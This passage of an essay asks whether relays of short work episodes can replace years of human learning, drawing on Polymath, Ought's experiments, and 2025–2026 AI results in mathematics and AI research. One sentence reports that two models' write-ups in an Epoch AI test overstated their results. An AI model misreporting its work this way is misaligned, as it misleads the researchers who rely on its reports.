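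*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it to new conditions. On a much longer rail, for instance, a quick start might matter less, and the last person in a chain might not know which weights to move. A tree doing research would face changes like this whenever it moved to a new problem.

### Mathematics in blog comments

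The Polymath projects came closer to research. In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if someone marks a fixed fraction of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small the fraction, the marks must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Gowers hoped that many small contributions would add up to a proof without any one person having to think very hard, and he discouraged people from working on an idea alone for weeks. After 37 days and about 800 substantial comments from 27 people, he announced that they had probably succeeded.

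The comments were short, but the participants remembered the previous day's discussion and could read all of it. Several, including Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had decades of training. Polymath therefore shows that experts can share out a proof in small pieces while each keeps the whole problem in mind, but not that a succession of newcomers could.

In 2010 another Polymath group worked on a problem posed by Paul Erdős about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. He asked whether you can always choose a spacing d so that the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, up to some stopping point, add up to a total as far from zero as you like. The group reduced this to a question about sequences with more structure, but couldn't answer it. Five years later, a reader of Tao's blog suggested that Tao's latest research might be connected with the problem. Tao, who had been part of the 2010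 group, combined that research with the group's reduction and soon proved that the answer is yes. The reduction, which had been online all that time, was important to the proof, but completing it also took the reader's hint and a mathematician with the right training.

### Novices in relay against a novice who studies

Ought's relay and Mosaic sessions together used about 100 hours of work by educated adults, most of whom could already do the kind of task involved. By comparison, the fastest player in the chess survey needed about 3,000 hours to become a master. The experiments measured how well people can divide up hours of work, but they didn't test whether a series of beginners can replace someone who learns a subject over months.

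Nobody has run an experiment comparing a relay of people working in short shifts with individuals who study the same subject for months. Researchers could start with an invented branch of mathematics, so that no participant already knew it and no textbook explained it. Twenty beginners would each study it alone for 300 hours over six months. In the relay, 1,200 similar beginners would each spend fifteen minutes on it, for the same total of 300 hours, and leave notes for the next person. At $3 per ten minutes of work, one relay would cost $5,400. To allow for the time people spend reading notes, other relays could have ten times as many members and cost $54,000 each. Researchers could organise some of these larger relays as trees instead of single chains.

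Every month, everyone would get new problems in the subject. The experimenters would measure how much working time the relay needs, with its notes, to solve each one. A student who is learning should need less time as the months pass. If the relay's time fell as quickly, its notes would be substituting for much of the slow change that happens in a student.

Another group could work in fifteen-minute shifts and leave notes, but the same person would return each time. If these people kept up with the students while the relay fell behind, short sessions alone couldn't explain the relay's failure. The relay would probably have failed because its workers had no memory of earlier shifts. The hardest part might be recruiting thousands of beginners who would work without a language model's help.

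## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Language models would spoil such an experiment if participants used them, but the models' own results in 2025 and 2026 are also evidence. They proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but did badly at inventing new methods for AI research. Neither result is a clean test of the proposal, because developers don't build these systems the way Christiano suggested.

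### What the systems inherit

A model in Christiano's scheme would begin by copying people who think for a short time, whereas current language models begin by learning to predict an enormous amount of text, including textbooks and papers that people spent years preparing. This text contains many conclusions that people reached slowly, but little of the thinking that led to them. Developers then train the models further by reinforcement, which can teach them methods that nobody demonstrated, as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero.

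A current model may reason in writing for hours on a hard problem, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once that exchange text. Like the members of a tree, these copies can pass on their findings only in writing, unless developers train the model on them.

If one of these AI systems proves a theorem, that shows nobody's mind had to change over years during the search for the proof. It doesn't show that a model trained only on fifteen-minute recordings could have found the proof, because years of slow change went into the text the system was trained on, and the training process may have added more such change. Failures are just as ambiguous, since they may come from a limit on short episodes or from a gap in training that the next model won't have.

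### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests decomposition more directly, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. Leading models that tried to write out all the moves themselves usually managed no more than five or six discs.

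Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. In each call, the model received the overall strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of faulty reasoning.

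Suppose a call is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. Accepting a move only once it leads by three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so the whole solution comes out right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the actual run, every move was right.

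Voting works better when steps are short. If each call had to make many moves, votes would agree only when the whole sequence matched, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Voting also depends on calls making different mistakes, and they mostly did. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, although one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. If most copies make the same mistake, as ten copies of one person might with the necklace puzzle, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

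The researchers supplied the method for splitting the task and a strategy for solving it, though models often suggest that strategy themselves. They distinguished "insights" from "execution" and tested only execution. The puzzle also suits a chain of short episodes unusually well, because the positions of the 20 discs are a complete summary of everything that has happened so far. The experiment is a good answer to the worry that small errors would ruin a long chain, but it didn't require the model to form a new idea or learn anything between the first move and the last.

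In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues used some model calls to propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, and others to vote on the proposals. This gave promising results for multiplying large numbers, a task people already know how to divide up. They say the central open question is whether some important problems are impossible or impractical to split into such steps.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, leaves more of the splitting to the model. The text stays outside the context window. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), the model uses programs to read fragments of the text, starts new calls for subquestions, and adds their answers to what it has gathered. On OOLONG, a test of combining information from long documents, this method still did well with a million tokens, while models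 that read everything in one pass got much worse. In the model described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the call that solves a subproblem returns only its answer, not its working, which is the same narrow channel that worried Vaniver.

A system can find a workable way to split up its context during a task, and so handle a much bigger context than any of its parts can hold, though the model doesn't have to discover what a paragraph is before it can choose to read one. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. But a patient reader with the same document could give the same answers, so this is reproduction only in the sense of giving answers that people could already give.

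### Famous problems in days

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for 80 years. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no surrounding program to search for proof strategies. Gowers, who started the Polymath projects, called the disproof a milestone, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, with results in areas from coding theory to the study of infinite groups.

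In September OpenAI used far more computing power on one problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move. It was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars and used about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model working on their own. OpenAI began on 1 September, and Axios reported the solution on the 8th. If all the agents had worked day and night for that week, they would have put in 1.68 million hours, or 840 working years, which is much more thinking than a mathematician does in a career.

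On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But about 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

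When each problem gets its own prompt, the model can't use what it works out on one problem to help with the next. A mathematician who had made progress on 372 open problems would have changed as a mathematician by the end, but the model had the same weights for the last problem as for the first. It produced results that might have taken people many years, without developing as a person would.

Later that month, on 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. They had a computer-checked version of the proof in Lean the next day. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1991 and implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled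 the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that there is none for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

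These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a major discovery requires years of growth in one mind during the work. They are easier to reconcile with the view that the growth has to happen somewhere, because thousands of people had already spent their careers on waves, needles and determinants, and the models had been trained on what they wrote.

### New ideas or new combinations

Mathematicians who have read such proofs closely describe a mixture of old tools and new ideas. One of OpenAI's papers concerns quantum parallel repetition, or how fast players' chances fall when they have to win many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen identifies the paper's decisive step as a transformation that aligns a set of quantum states with one another. Such transformations are named after Armin Uhlmann, who studied them in the 1970s, but Yuen treats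 this use of one as a new idea.

The paper has pages of routine preparation and then introduces this step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. A Lean version confirmed the result, but Yuen said it "doesn't give me any understanding". A human reader therefore had to find the idea and see why it mattered, much as Heaviside did with Maxwell's *Treatise*, though on a far smaller scale. For the Erdős conjecture, outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the argument.

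Credit has been a recurring problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that she and others recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited" in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems about fluids with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work.

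The same question came up in physics. In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

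On these accounts the models look more like Grossmann, who knew where to find Riemann's geometry, than like Einstein, who needed a new idea of what gravity was. The comparison may be unfair, because most human proofs also combine known methods, and it can take years to see whether a trick in one proof is the start of a new subject. OpenAI says the disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. If Piantadosi is right that a new concept can be a short program built from old operations, there may be no clear line between finding a very good combination and forming a concept. Combining existing ideas has at least achieved much more than critics of short episodes had reason to expect.

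People also chose the problems, so a system that can answer Erdős's questions has not yet shown that it could have asked them. Good conjectures come from slow change, since somebody had to learn a subject well enough to see what was worth asking and roughly what the answer should be. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thinks that the only barrier to a result is often asking the right question and letting the model work. He quotes a report that two other models could prove the existence of non-sofic groups, one of the ten results, in an ordinary chat once somebody asked.

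### Research without an answer key

In AI research, unlike in Lean, there is often no quick way to tell a promising idea from a poor one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tested whether models could come up with promising ideas. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

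Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Applying or rebuilding a known method is the easiest kind of reproduction. Their prior knowledge also shows how quickly such a test stops being valid, since the next model may learn an idea in training once people publish it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work that answers their own question differently. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended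 AI research* argues that this kind of test is still needed, because benchmarks with checkable answers leave out much of what researchers do.

The public history of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fits this pattern. An AI system shares credit with a person for four records from late 2025 and early 2026, which involve changes such as better use of memory and a new minimum learning rate. Human researchers working on the same program had developed an optimisation method called Muon, which cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. But four records are too few to show that AI systems have fewer deep ideas than people, especially as most human records are small refinements too.

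METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, included some tasks that depend on judgement in its November 2026 tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement much like a referee's when deciding that a proof is hopeless. On designing tests, though, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

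That improvement came from training new models, as supporters of the third position expect. Developers built a successor to the model that METR tested in 2025, perhaps partly with that model's help, but the earlier model did not itself become a better judge by designing tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate reflects the work of the company's many experienced staff as well as its models, and Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence from the published report.

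### Hours of work and years of training

Models do better on the smaller jobs that make up most research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 23 per cent without help in March and 46 per cent in October. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

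A researcher who hands over a three-hour task may have worked with the same code for a year. She knows which test always fails for no good reason and which file nobody should touch, but may not think to mention either. An agent that starts from her instructions is like a newcomer working from notes. Collins would call what she leaves out relational tacit knowledge. Some failures probably happen because the agent lacks it, but OpenAI's figures don't show how many.

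METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

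METR timed people who already had the relevant expertise, so such a figure doesn't show whether short episodes can replace years of development. When a skilled programmer takes 27 hours over a task, the 27 hours don't include the ten years in which she became skilled. A horizon of one working year would mean that a model can do what an expert does in a year, but it would be little evidence of whether the model can do what turns a beginner into that expert.

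The length of a task isn't a steady measure of its difficulty for an AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Early gains between two and 30 minutes, about the length of the episodes in the proposal, were poor evidence that models would soon manage work that takes people all day, although models did manage it by late 2026.

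The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become about 12 or 62.

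Data from inside AI companies suggest a much shorter task horizon than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which is about twelve minutes, and 177 times his estimate from Google's, which is about nine. Both are shorter than one of Ought's episodes.

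Together with OpenAI's own figure, this suggests that the success rate falls from 80 per cent on twelve-minute tasks to a little under 50 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, a gentle decline for tasks ten to twenty times as long. If running out of time to think were the main difficulty, short tasks should almost always succeed and long ones almost always fail. Many of the failures on short tasks must have some other cause, such as unclear instructions or impossible tasks. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect system would complete only 80 per cent of them, whatever their length.

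### Models that stop in 1913

None of these results separates what a model can discover from what it has read. Researchers might be able to separate the two by training a model only on old text and giving it problems that were solved later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several models trained only on old text, including TimeCapsuleLLM, GPT-1900 and talkie, the model that decoded the cipher in Python. Telling a modern model to pretend that it lives in 1900 isn't a reliable substitute, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

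Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Nearly all of the text comes from scanned paper, and modern programs for reading scans can insert facts from their own training. Talkie's developers used older text-recognition software for this reason. A very small amount of leaked text can ruin an experiment. A modern linear algebra textbook of 200,000 tokens would make up less than a millionth of talkie's 260 billion tokens.

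*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check whether text from after a model's cutoff date leaked into its training data. The researchers gave models short descriptions of 2,344 historical events, each with its year, and measured how poorly the models predicted the text. Predictions began to worsen around each model's cutoff date and were worse overall for later events, as expected if little had leaked. The researchers also asked the models about the events directly. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff points to a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern history book included by mistake.

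These checks show what a model knows, but Byrnes's question is about what it could come to understand. A model trained on text up to 1913 can't settle his example of linear algebra, because Cayley and Grassmann had done their work on it decades earlier. General relativity would be a better subject. A model trained on text up to the end of 1911 would have Riemann's geometry and Einstein's idea about free fall, but none of the equations in the Zurich notebook. Researchers could first give it a modern course on the theory and ask questions the course doesn't answer. They could then give a fresh copy of the model only the problem and the orbit of Mercury.

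If the second copy found the theory, it would have reached a result that took Einstein eight years, with no later physicist's work to copy. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1912 than modern models train on, and the model might just be a weak reasoner in general. A partial control would be to train a model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, including relativity, and test whether it can at least use the theory.
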